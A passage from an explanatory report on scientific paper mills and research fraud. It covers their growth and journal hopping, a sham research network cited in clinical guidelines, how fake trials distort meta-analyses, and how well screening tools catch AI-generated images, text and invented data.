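A larger doubt is that most of the genuine papers in the tests came from elite journals or well-funded research systems, so the program may partly have learned to tell distinguished work from routine work. It flagged 36 per cent of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, compared with 2 per cent of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues respond that the program raised few false alarms, and that 90 per cent of the mill papers it missed came from China. But any genuine papers from Chinese institutions in the tests came from four leading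 journals, so the tests could not measure how often the program would wrongly flag an ordinary, honest paper from a Chinese hospital.

### How fast is it growing?

To measure growth, Richardson and colleagues combined lists of suspected mill papers that experts had compiled, mostly by looking for unexpected similarities between articles. The combined list had 32,786 papers. They plotted the number by year of publication and did the same for retracted papers, papers with comments on PubPeer and all scientific articles. The right-hand column below shows annual growth, calculated as 2^(1/T) − 1 for a quantity that doubles every T years.

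| Articles | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All scientific articles | 15.0 years | 5% |
| Articles with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected mill products | 1.5 years | 59% |

At these rates, suspected paper mill output would grow a hundredfold in ten years, while the literature as a whole would grow by about 60 per cent. Mills could not sustain that growth for long. Richardson and colleagues projected their trends forward from 2020, before ChatGPT was released, so the doubling time cannot include any effect of it.

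The list contains only papers that somebody caught. If volunteers searched harder each year, the number of suspected fakes would rise even if the number of actual fakes stayed the same. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may always have been common and only recently been discovered.

The cancer study avoids part of this problem because it applied one test to every year. The program flagged about 1 per cent of papers in the early 2000s and more than 15 per cent by the early 2020s. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022, when the share passed 10 per cent even in the most-cited tenth of journals. However, most of the retracted papers used to train the program dated from 2013 to 2023, so it may have missed older mill papers written from different templates. That would make the rise look steeper than it was.

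ChatGPT came out only in the last days of November 2022, so it cannot explain the rise up to the peak.

The number of flagged papers then fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Publishers may have begun to stop more mill papers, or PubMed may not yet have indexed all the recent papers. Mills may also have switched to AI-written text that no longer resembles their old templates, in which case the number of fakes could have kept rising.

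### How mills grew by changing journals

Indexes such as Scopus and Web of Science can drop a journal over concerns about its editing, and papers in that journal may then earn a paper mill's customers no credit. To study how one seller, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), dealt with this, Richardson and colleagues used archived copies of its website to track the list of journals in which it can guarantee publication.

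ARDA's list of journals grew from 14 in January 2018 to more than 70 in 2021, and stood at 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped 13 (33 per cent) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5 per cent of all Scopus journals active that year. When Scopus dropped a group of these journals in 2020 and 2021, ARDA removed them from its site in May 2021 and then added new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping".

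Some of the papers had nothing to do with their journal's subject, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV care. In five journals the team examined closely, between 34 and 99 per cent of articles fell outside the journal's stated subject.

Most of ARDA's expansion came before ChatGPT, and it depended on access to journals rather than on easier writing. Scopus and Web of Science each stop indexing about a hundred journals a year, but about ten times as many journals publish suspected paper mill articles, so sellers have plenty of others to use when one is dropped.

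### Why more papers do not mean more fraud

Researchers who use AI appear to write more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 in three large collections. To learn what AI-assisted text looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the wording of the two versions. They counted an author as an AI adopter from the first abstract that showed strong enough signs of AI.

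The team compared adopters' output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who had not adopted AI. Adopters posted 36 per cent more papers in a collection dominated by physics, mathematics and computing, 53 per cent more in biology and 60 per cent more in the social sciences. The increase also varied with the author's background, from 23.7 per cent for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3 per cent for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia.

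Those differences suggest that much of the gain came from help with English. A researcher who writes up a real experiment in a few days instead of a few weeks can publish more without inventing anything. The study looked for signs of AI in the wording of abstracts and did not check whether the results were genuine.

Even the link between AI use and output may not be entirely causal. Someone who posts many papers has more chances to trigger the detector, so a productive period could make an author look as if they had just started using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established cause and effect.

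They also found that polished writing had become a misleading sign of quality. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been accepted if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

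Acceptance measures a paper's quality rather than its honesty, so reviewers may accept a skilful fake and reject an honest but dull paper. The finding still matters for fraud, because awkward prose was once one of the easiest signs to spot that a manuscript deserved a closer look. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would penalise little-known honest researchers, including many of those who gained most from help with English.

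### Is AI or the pressure to publish the main cause?

The best evidence for an effect of AI comes from invented references. In Maxim Topaz's audit of medical papers, the rate of invented references in the last quarter of 2025 was 51.3 per 10,000 papers, about 13 times the 2023 rate, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Chatbots probably account for most of the increase, but the increase is a poor measure of deliberate fraud because many of the authors may only have been careless.

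AI has also made the text and data of a fake paper cheaper to produce, which should increase the number of fake papers. Spick and colleagues found far more papers on public health datasets than expected from earlier trends. But some of those papers are sound, and for some datasets the surge in papers began before ChatGPT.

McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026), however, argue in *Beyond Retractions* that paper mills, fake peer reviews and citation rings all grew out of a "publish or perish" culture that predates generative AI. A chatbot also cannot supply everything a mill sells. Customers pay for acceptance in an indexed journal, which may require a cooperative editor or a fake reviewer. If getting the paper accepted is the hard part, cheaper text will increase mills' sales only modestly.

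The dispute is hard to settle because paper mill output was already doubling every year and a half. At that rate, it would have quadrupled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025 anyway, so a fourfold rise would not be evidence that AI had an effect. Even with a smaller rise, AI could have contributed, since growth might have slowed sharply without it.

AI could also change who commits fraud. A doctor who needs one paper for a promotion may now be able to produce a fake alone with a chatbot instead of buying one from a paper mill. Counts of mill papers would miss these fakes and so underestimate AI's effect, particularly if the fakes lacked the copied images and standard phrases that investigators look for.

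The pressure to publish, and the trade that serves it, explain the growth in fraud up to 2022 better than AI does. They also explain why anyone would want to use AI for fraud. Since then, AI has probably made matters worse, but the evidence on fabricated studies is too weak to say by how much. When Richardson discussed the 2025 study, he spoke of AI mainly as a future threat. In Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise*, he says that a system unprepared for existing fraud is "certainly not prepared" for what generative AI can do.

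### From a sham research network to clinical guidelines

The Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network presented itself as an international group of scientists. In March 2022 an academic complained on Twitter that another paper had plagiarised theirs. Investigators examining the accused paper noticed that one author had given two almost identical email addresses. The paper also acknowledged support from the Pharmakon network, which did not appear in a standard registry of research organisations.

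McIntosh and colleagues call the network a "fabricated research collective". They identified 120 papers and book chapters that named it as an author's affiliation, as a funder or in the acknowledgements. These publications had 312 authors in 40 countries and came from 12 publishers, including some of the largest. Half of the publications had at least 41 citations. By late 2025, publishers had retracted only three publications that named the network.

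A follow-up study, *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026), examined where such work is cited. Of nearly 2,000 publications, 57 were cited in policy documents, 12 in clinical guidelines and 480 in patents. McIntosh also traced 278 authors after the network was exposed in 2022. More than 90 per cent continued to publish, and 23 per cent had links to a grant.

It is unclear how many of the 2,000 publications had co-authors who paid to be listed. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes each as having a co-author who listed the network as an affiliation, but the earlier full-text search found only 140 publications that mentioned the network. The larger set therefore probably includes other work by the same people, some of which may be legitimate. That would make the citation counts less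 alarming.

A citation does not prove that a paper changed anyone's decision. A guideline may cite hundreds of studies, some only to dismiss them. A paper with purchased authorship may be scientifically sound, in which case the harm is the undeserved credit. That credit can be valuable. Few of the network's authors held grants, but those who did were associated with more than $117 million in public funding.

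The network was active between 2019 and 2022, so ChatGPT played little or no part in it. But the case shows that dubious work can spread widely after ordinary journals publish it, and an AI-generated paper could spread in the same way.

### How one fake trial can change a medical conclusion

Doctors often rely on meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, warn that mills are distorting the evidence base in medicine. Meta-analyses are especially exposed because they give more weight to studies that report more precise results. In the simplest version, the combined effect is:

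combined effect = Σ(wᵢxᵢ) / Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

Here xᵢ is the effect that study i reports, and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as the number of patients grows.

Suppose five honest trials of a useless drug each find an effect of 0, with a standard error of 0.2. Each has a weight of 25. A forger then publishes a larger, invented trial with an effect of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.1, which has a weight of 100. The combined effect becomes 50/225, or 0.22, with a standard error of 0.07. This is highly significant by the usual test, so a single fake trial makes a useless drug look effective.

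Many analysts use a method that allows for real differences between trials and gives an outlier less weight. In this example, a common version reduces the combined effect to 0.11, which is no longer significant. The method offers less protection against several fake trials that report similar results, since they would not look like outliers. A paper mill working from a template could easily produce such a group. Inventing extra patients also takes almost no effort, so a forger can give a fake trial more weight than honest ones that took years to run.

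The risk varies by field. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of research on RNA, a molecule that helps cells use their genes. The retraction rate was about 0.1 per cent for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but peaked at around 4 per cent for studies of microRNAs in cancer and of long non-coding RNAs. In some journals it exceeded 10 per cent. Anyone who combines studies from the areas with high rates is likely to include some that publishers will later retract, as well as undetected fakes.

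### When AI tools repeat discredited research

Fake papers can also reach readers through AI. A language model trained on a paper before its retraction may keep repeating its claims, because the retraction notice does not remove what the model learned. An AI tool that searches the web can find a copy without the notice. Richardson and colleagues warn that language models cannot yet reliably tell sound research from fraudulent research.

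A tool that excluded every retracted paper would still draw on most suspected mill papers. Of the 29,956 that Richardson and colleagues could find in the OpenAlex index, publishers had retracted 8,589, or 28.7 per cent. The team expects that only about a quarter of suspected mill papers will ever be retracted.

AI search may also lead readers to papers that have had less scrutiny. Kusumegi and colleagues studied visits to a preprint collection after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Bing users began to open newer and less-cited papers, compared with people who arrived from Google. This can help good work by little-known authors find an audience. But critics have had less time to find faults in these papers, and fewer people have tried to build on them.

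Invented references have also begun to spread from paper to paper. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Topaz described an article in which 18 of the 30 references were fake, and said other papers were already citing some of the fake ones.

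## Can software tell a generated scientific image from a real one?

Software can often find copied or edited parts of a scientific image, but it is much less reliable at recognising an image that AI made from scratch. Detectors can do well on images from the generators they were trained on, but they usually do much worse on images from other generators or on files that have been compressed or resized. In a test on western blots, three free detectors raised so many false alarms that most of their warnings would be wrong if fakes were rare. One company reports far lower error rates for its specialised detector, but there is little independent evidence.

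### Searching for copied and edited regions

Some tools look for reused images by comparing a manuscript's images with one another and with a database of published figures. The American Society for Microbiology uses one called Imagetwin. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long trial at the society's 15 journals. Staff screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts and confirmed duplicated images in 248 of them. Most of the problems were unintentional, such as a placeholder image that the authors had forgotten to replace.

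An image specialist checked each of Imagetwin's warnings by eye, then overlaid the two pictures in Photoshop and subtracted one from the other, which turns identical areas black. Anyone can repeat this check, so a journal doesn't have to trust the software.

Other tools look for an altered region within a picture. For *Rescind*, Nandi and Natarajan (2026) assembled about 582,000 biomedical images to train and test such tools. They altered most of the images by duplicating, inserting or removing part of the picture, sometimes with an image generator. They also built Integscan, a detector that marks the suspect area.

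They tested Integscan on figures from published papers and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of manipulated and genuine images that the detector classifies correctly, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of misses. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Integscan scored 0.776 at finding content duplicated between images, compared with 0.438 for the next best method. For duplication within one image, it scored 0.793 against 0.569. It scored lower, about 0.6, at outlining the copied area. The paper also gives much higher scores on another measure for some of the same test images, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

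Tools that look for reused images or edited regions don't suit a wholly generated image, which has no earlier copy and no edited region. A search for reuse could still catch a paper mill that used the same generated blot twice, and Integscan can look for an AI-made patch in a real photograph.

### Looking for traces of a generator

Unless the image carries a hidden watermark from an AI company, software must infer its origin from statistical traces. Many generators start with a small picture and enlarge it in steps, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. To find this pattern, a detector subtracts a smoothed copy of the image, leaving only the finest detail. It then applies a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each repeating pattern is present. A regular pattern appears as a sharp peak in the result.

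*Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* (Cardenuto, Mandelli and colleagues, 2024) looked for such peaks in blots. Different generators can leave different traces, so the paper suggests the method might eventually help identify a paper mill.

Generators also leave traces in an image's texture. In an earlier study, Mandelli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, counted how often a pixel of one brightness lay a fixed distance from a pixel of another. They summarised the counts in several ways, one of which was homogeneity:

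homogeneity = Σ Cᵢⱼ / (1 + (i − j)²)

Here Cᵢⱼ is the share of pixel pairs with brightness levels i and j. Pairs of similar brightness count most, so a smooth texture gets a high score. The detector learned the range in which real blots usually score and flagged images outside it.

The team also tried a detector trained on real and generated photographs of subjects such as faces and animals. Neither detector's training data included generated blots. The test used 14,200 pieces of real blots and 24,000 fakes generated by three GANs and one diffusion model, DDPM. The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image.

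| Detector and generator | Unaltered | Compressed as JPEG | Shrunk by half and enlarged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs: Pix2pix | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Trained on photographs: CycleGAN | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Trained on photographs: StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Trained on photographs: DDPM | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Trained on real blots: Pix2pix | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
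| Trained on real blots: CycleGAN | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Trained on real blots: StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Trained on real blots: DDPM | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Both detectors did well on unaltered images. But after resizing, the detector trained on photographs rated the genuine blot as more suspicious than the DDPM fake in about four out of five pairs. The detector trained on blots held up better, but its results overstate how well it would work in practice. Mandelli and colleagues tried many texture measurements and reported the best one for each generator, whereas an editor with a suspect blot would not know which generator to assume.

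*Robust Source Attribution of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images* (2024), a preliminary report in Loyola University Chicago's research catalogue, describes a frequency-based method that outperformed earlier ones, including on compressed images.

### Compression, resizing and new generators

JPEG compression discards fine detail, including many of the traces that image generators leave. Resizing blends old pixels into new ones, so it can blur a repeating pattern or change its spacing. Authors and journals routinely compress and resize images when they prepare a paper.

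Newer generators cause a different problem, because a detector trained on one program's images may miss fakes made by another. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on 72,965 real scientific figures and 150,807 fakes made with recent generators from Google and OpenAI. Used as supplied, the detectors caught between 0.2 and 15.3 per cent of the fakes.

The team then retrained the detectors on scientific figures. Detectors trained on OpenAI's images caught 87.5 per cent of OpenAI fakes on average, but only 26.1 per cent of Google's. Those trained on Google's images caught 83.3 per cent of Google fakes and 48.7 per cent of OpenAI's.

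Training on both generators worked much better. The best detector, Effort, averaged 95.6 per cent accuracy across real, OpenAI and Google figures. Light JPEG compression reduced this to 71.6 per cent, only about five points above the 66.7 per cent that a program would score by calling every figure fake.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested detection systems using 25 generators and seven kinds of academic image, including micrographs, medical scans and charts. The systems' average accuracy was below 50 per cent for 11 of the generators. The most accurate specialist detector, AIDE, was right 79.5 per cent of the time. But it scored only 44.7 per cent on a measure that gives real and fake images equal weight, which suggests that it labelled almost everything fake. AIDE had the opposite problem in the test by Hu and colleagues, where it passed 89 per cent of real figures but caught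 only 15 per cent of fakes. A detector's error rates can therefore differ greatly from one collection of images to another.

General-purpose chatbots did better with lettering. When judging whether the text in an image was AI-made, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.1 per cent for people. This could help detect generated images with garbled labels, like the rat figure, but not unlabelled blots.

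Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test for blots in *GAN-Blot*. They built their own image generator, checked 360 of its images by hand for plausibility, and ran six general detectors on them. Three of the detectors caught none. The best caught 18.9 per cent, but it also flagged an even larger share, 34.4 per cent, of cropped genuine blots from a laboratory.

Cardenuto and colleagues' method did no better. Shao and colleagues tried all 120 of its standard configurations, and the median accuracy was 49.5 per cent (guessing would give 50). The test images came from a generator designed for blots, which few forgers would have, so these results may not apply to images from ChatGPT. But they show that a detector made specially for blots can fail on images from a generator that wasn't used to develop it.

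### Three free detectors on western blots

An editor or reviewer who suspects a figure might check it with a free online AI detector. Gosselin tested the first three that came up in a Google search in May 2024. He made 48 fake blots with ChatGPT and took 48 genuine ones from articles published in 2015, before such fakes were a realistic possibility. He cropped every blot to four lanes, the vertical tracks that each hold one sample, and counted an image as flagged if the detector put the probability that it was AI-generated above 50 per cent.

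| Detector | Fakes flagged, out of 48 | Genuine blots flagged, out of 48 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 | 22 | 95.8% | 54.2% |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 | 18.8% | 87.5% |
| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 | 70.8% | 41.7% |

The detector Is It AI? flagged nearly all the fakes but also almost half of the genuine blots. The other two detectors were only slightly more likely to flag a fake than a real image.

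When Gosselin cropped the same blots to two lanes, Is It AI? missed 20 fakes instead of two, but its false alarms fell from 22 to four, so its overall accuracy stayed at 75 per cent. Whether the detector flags a screenshot could therefore depend on how tightly an editor crops it.

The study's fake images all came from one generator and are now more than two years old. Newer fakes may be harder to detect. Is It AI? had an AUC of 0.90 in this study, but Luo and colleagues measured 0.733 in 2026 on different images.

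### Why most flags can be wrong

Half the blots in the experiment were fake. In a journal's submissions the share is probably far smaller, which greatly reduces the positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that really are fake:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Nobody knows what proportion of all images are fake, but suppose it is 2 per cent. Among 1,000 images, 20 would be fake, and the detector Is It AI? would flag about 19 of them. It would also flag about 449 of the 980 genuine ones, so only 19 of its 468 flags, or about 4 per cent, would be right.

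If 2 per cent of images were fake, 3 per cent of the images flagged by Hive Moderation would be fake, and 2.4 per cent of those flagged by Illuminarty. A flag from Illuminarty would therefore add almost no information.

Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious, for instance because the authors have had several retractions. This would raise the proportion of fakes among the images tested, but even if half were fake, about a third of the flags from Is It AI? would still be wrong.

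Errors also add up over a paper. Hive Moderation had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three, at 12.5 per cent. If a paper contains 20 genuine images and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − 0.125)²⁰ = 0.93

At that rate, 93 per cent of honest papers of this kind would get at least one flag. The 12.5 per cent comes from only six errors in 48 images, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 6 per cent, in which case about 70 per cent of the papers would still get a flag. Images in one paper often come from the same equipment and go through the same compression, so errors may cluster in some papers. Fewer than 93 per cent of papers would then be flagged, but their authors would face several false alarms at once.

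### The vendor's figures and the independent evidence

Journals that screen images routinely are more likely to use a paid tool made for scientific figures. Proofig's *AI-Generated Image Detection* gives the company's own figures for such a tool:

| Type of image | Fakes detected | False alarms | Genuine images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western blots | 97.68% | 0.0020% | 250,000 |
| Microscopy | 95.41% | 0.0093% | 200,000 |

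The tool wrongly flags about five in every 250,000 genuine blot images. If 2 per cent of blots were fake, 99.9 per cent of the images it flagged would be fake. Assuming 20 blots per paper, it would wrongly flag an image in only about one in 2,500 papers with no fake blots.

If these rates hold in practice, a flag would be strong evidence that an image was generated. But Proofig does not state how many generated images it used or which programs made them, and the detection rate depends heavily on both.

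The only independent test of the tool found for this report was very small. Shao and colleagues paid to have a selection of their generated blots screened by Proofig and Imagetwin, and both services reported no AI-generated images. If Proofig caught 97.68 per cent of all fake blots and its misses were independent, it would miss three in a row only about once in 80,000 attempts. The misses were probably not independent, since one generator made all the images. The result shows that the company's figures do not extend to every generator, though it doesn't disprove them for the fakes the company tested.

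Elisabeth Bik considers both tools unreliable for detecting AI-made images. She told Times Higher Education that they may also flag low-contrast images from older papers, probably by mistake. Chaturvedi and colleagues recommend image screening, but in 2025 they also considered tools for detecting AI-generated images not yet reliable.

Missed fakes and false alarms have different consequences. If Proofig caught only a tenth of fake blots but its false-alarm rate was as low as the company reports, about 99 per cent of its flags would still be right. A clean result, though, would be little evidence that a blot was genuine. If it caught as many fakes as the company reports but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine blots, a third of its flags would be wrong. The test by Shao and colleagues provides evidence on missed fakes, but apart from Bik's experience there is almost no independent evidence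 on false alarms, which matter most to an accused author.

### What a flag can justify

When software flags an image as reused, editors and authors can compare it with the matching picture, but a flag for AI generation usually comes with only a score, which nobody can check by looking at the image. Proofig itself advises users to treat a flag as "a signal to look closer, not as a verdict" and to compare the image with the original data. Jinjin Gu told Times Higher Education that a detector should not be the only basis for accusing someone of misconduct.

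A flag can justify asking the authors for the original files, such as the uncropped blot and the records of the experiment. But in the microbiology society's trial, resolving a case of duplication took about 14 emails on average. A journal that used one of the free detectors would have to ask for these files from most honest authors with many blots in their papers.

If the tool is more selective, asking authors for the original data can settle cases that the software cannot. The society's editors formally consulted on 12 difficult duplication cases and withdrew acceptance in six, because the authors had no satisfactory explanation or did not provide the original data. A journal can handle a suspected AI image in the same way, without proving how it was made.

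## Can screening catch generated text, invented data and paper-mill manuscripts?

Screening catches some fraudulent papers, mainly those made carelessly or with outdated tools. Language models don't leave the garbled synonyms that exposed thousands of earlier papers, and AI-text detectors cannot distinguish a forger from an honest author who used a chatbot. Arithmetic checks still find impossible averages, but a forger who calculates the averages from invented records will pass. Clues from outside the manuscript, such as the authors' past work and their links to one another, should stay useful for longer, though they expose paper mills better than they expose people who forge alone.

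### Garbled synonyms

The Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that Guillaume Cabanac runs, searches the scientific literature for signs of trouble, including tortured phrases from a list of more than 8,000. Its *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* flags an article that contains at least five of these phrases or a single obvious one, such as "sign to clamor". Only 3 per cent of the articles with at least one match meet this standard. A looser rule would flag far more papers, but an odd expression on its own may be harmless.

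Several listed phrases in one article are strong evidence of copying. When the list had only 550 phrases, at least 98 per cent of articles with two or more turned out to be plagiarised, according to CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research agency. Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues later compared the screener with a new search program in *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, and examined 200 results. Both programs correctly found listed phrases in 100 of them. Another 48 were false alarms caused by faults in the database or the screener's queries, and the new program missed phrases in the other 52. The 200 were not a random sample, and the team checked whether the phrases were in the text, not whether the articles were fraudulent.

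Publishers act on these flags. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that the physics publisher IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers containing tortured phrases, although its figures for the three series involved add up to 80. One paper used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for smart grids and smart homes.

Publishers vary widely in the share of their flagged papers that they have retracted. The Problematic Paper Screener's *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* shows that by September 2026, IOP had retracted 335 of 438 (76 per cent), the engineering society IEEE 4,050 of 8,815 (46 per cent), and AIP Publishing 12 of 980 (1 per cent). Some of these rates are too low because publishers do not always record retractions in the shared database that the screener uses.

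"Text spinners" produce tortured phrases because they take synonyms from a thesaurus. A language model chooses words that fit the context, so it will normally write "heart failure" rather than "cardiovascular breakdown". Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* describes how Cabanac could reproduce the phrases in one retracted paper with a text spinner but not with language models. Screening for tortured phrases therefore misses anyone who switches from a spinner to a chatbot.

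Not everyone has switched, as the screener has flagged 657 papers from one computing conference held in 2024 and 418 from another, well after ChatGPT's release. But a fall in the number of flagged papers would not mean that fewer people were copying. The same caution applies to Scancar and colleagues' cancer-paper classifier.

### Why AI-text detectors do not find fraud

Many AI-text detectors measure how easily a language model can predict the words in a passage. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors flag very predictable text. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) tested four detectors on 100 original abstracts and on versions that language models had polished. The table shows how many of each 100 the detectors classified as AI-written, for three of the four models.

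| Detector | Original | Polished by DeepSeek | Polished by ChatGPT | Polished by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectLLM | 17 | 18 | 17 | 25 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Log-likelihood | 18 | 22 | 23 | 28 |
| Log-rank | 14 | 15 | 14 | 23 |

None of the detectors separated the two groups well. Fast-DetectGPT raised few false alarms only because it flagged almost nothing. Polished abstracts keep much of the author's own wording, so detectors might do better on text that a chatbot wrote from scratch. But they can also be badly wrong about text written without a chatbot. Dominy mentions one that rated the US Declaration of Independence as 98.51 per cent AI-generated.

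Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would be a poor test for fraud, because so many honest authors use AI. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* reports an estimate that authors used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, or about 200,000 papers. Holzwarth and colleagues found that by 2025 most biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Such a detector would flag all of these papers and miss a fabricated study written without AI.

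The telltale words also change. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that the use of "delve" and several other words common in chatbot text fell sharply in abstracts soon after researchers drew attention to them in early 2024. The use of "significant", which is also common in chatbot text but looks less odd, kept rising. Some authors had apparently begun to remove words that might reveal they had used a chatbot.

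*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) examined more than 600,000 abstracts and found a shift towards longer words and lower readability across research fields. Translation tools and new writing conventions may have contributed. This shift could make a detector less reliable if it was trained on older papers as examples of human writing.

### Do fraudulent papers use different language?

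Some researchers have looked for signs of dishonesty in a paper's wording. A 2016 study of about 250 fraudulent papers found that they used vaguer and more technical language than genuine ones. Markowitz (2026), in *Retractions Revisited*, repeated the test with 800 papers retracted for fraud and 800 unretracted papers. He matched each fraudulent paper with an unretracted one from the same journal and year, and nearly always on the same topic.

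A word-counting program scored every paper for obfuscation, meaning language that makes claims harder to assess. The score rises with jargon, abstract wording and causal terms such as "because", and falls with positive words and readability. The size of the difference between the groups is:

d = (average score of fraudulent papers − average score of genuine papers) / standard deviation

The result was 0.27, which is small. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen fraudulent paper would score higher than a randomly chosen genuine one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

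A program using the five components of the score classified 60.7 per cent of papers correctly. Adding about 100 other language features raised this to 71.6 per cent. The best program, which used the papers' words and two-word phrases directly, reached 75.6 per cent, with a sensitivity of 77.4 per cent and a specificity of 73.9 per cent. This is too weak for screening, because if 2 per cent of submissions were fraudulent, only about 6 per cent of the papers it flagged would be. Markowitz also concludes that language is not a reliable enough way to identify future fraud, though it could support an investigation.

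This time, the fraudulent papers were easier to read than the genuine ones, the reverse of the 2016 result. Markowitz suggests that paper mills may write in a simple, formulaic style. Readability is a risky basis for suspicion because the pattern reversed within a decade.

Most of the difference in obfuscation was associated with fewer adjectives in the fraudulent papers. Markowitz attributes this to people having fewer details to draw on when they describe something that never happened. A language model can supply plausible details for an imaginary experiment, so this clue may become less useful too. The study did not analyse AI-written papers separately. It also did not match authors by country or first language, so part of the difference may reflect the authors' backgrounds rather than dishonesty.

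### Checking whether the numbers are possible

Numbers can be impossible regardless of how well an author writes. Suppose 20 people answer a question by choosing a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers must add up to a whole number, and the average is that total divided by 20, so every possible average is a multiple of 0.05. A paper that reports an average of 3.47 must contain an error, because the total would have to be:

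3.47 × 20 = 69.4

A total of 69 gives 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. Nothing in between is possible.

The GRIM test checks whether a published average of whole-number answers is possible given the number of people who answered. It needs only those two figures, but it works only for small groups. With 20 people, an average invented at random to two decimal places has a one-in-five chance of being possible. With 100 people, every such average is possible, so the test can't detect invented ones. The same happens if 20 people each answer five questions and the paper reports the average of all 100 answers. A failed test can also have an innocent cause, such as a typing error or a participant who skipped the question.

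Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) review several related checks in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper. SPRITE reconstructs sets of answers that could have produced a reported average and spread, which may show that only absurd data would fit. The Carlisle method examines how similar the groups in a trial were before treatment. Random allocation leaves small differences between them, so groups that are too alike or too different are suspicious. A strict version of the method, applied to 5,087 trials, flagged about 1.6 per cent of those that had not been retracted.

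GRIM, SPRITE and Statcheck catch people who type invented results straight into a table. Mo and colleagues point out that these checks find nothing if a forger creates plausible patient records and calculates the statistics from them correctly. That once took expertise, but AI systems can now do both.

A newer method looks for signs that a language model invented a table. Huang, Peng and Qu (2026), in *TAB-AUDIT*, collected 1,012 genuine papers about language technology and had GPT-4o write 976 fake ones on similar topics. They then used another language model to measure how predictable each table was. The measure, called perplexity, is:

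perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of pieces of text in the table, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th piece, given the pieces before it. High perplexity means the text was hard to predict. Huang and colleagues calculated it separately for a table's digits and for its headings and labels. The headings in fake tables were about as predictable as those in real ones, but the fake tables more often had digits that were unusual for a table with such ordinary headings. Real tables also had more consistent arithmetic relationships between neighbouring values.

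With these and other features, the detector reached an AUC of 0.987 on fakes from GPT-4o and 0.883 on fakes from GPT-5.2, a newer model that it had not been trained on. Three doctoral students who looked at 50 of the tables scored 0.66. The detector is promising, but like image detectors, it has difficulty with new generators. The test covered one field and did not include AI-written papers that report real experiments, so it is unclear whether the detector would wrongly flag such papers.

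### What individual records add

A published table may contain a dozen averages calculated from thousands of measurements, so a checker who has the underlying data file has many more chances to find a mistake.

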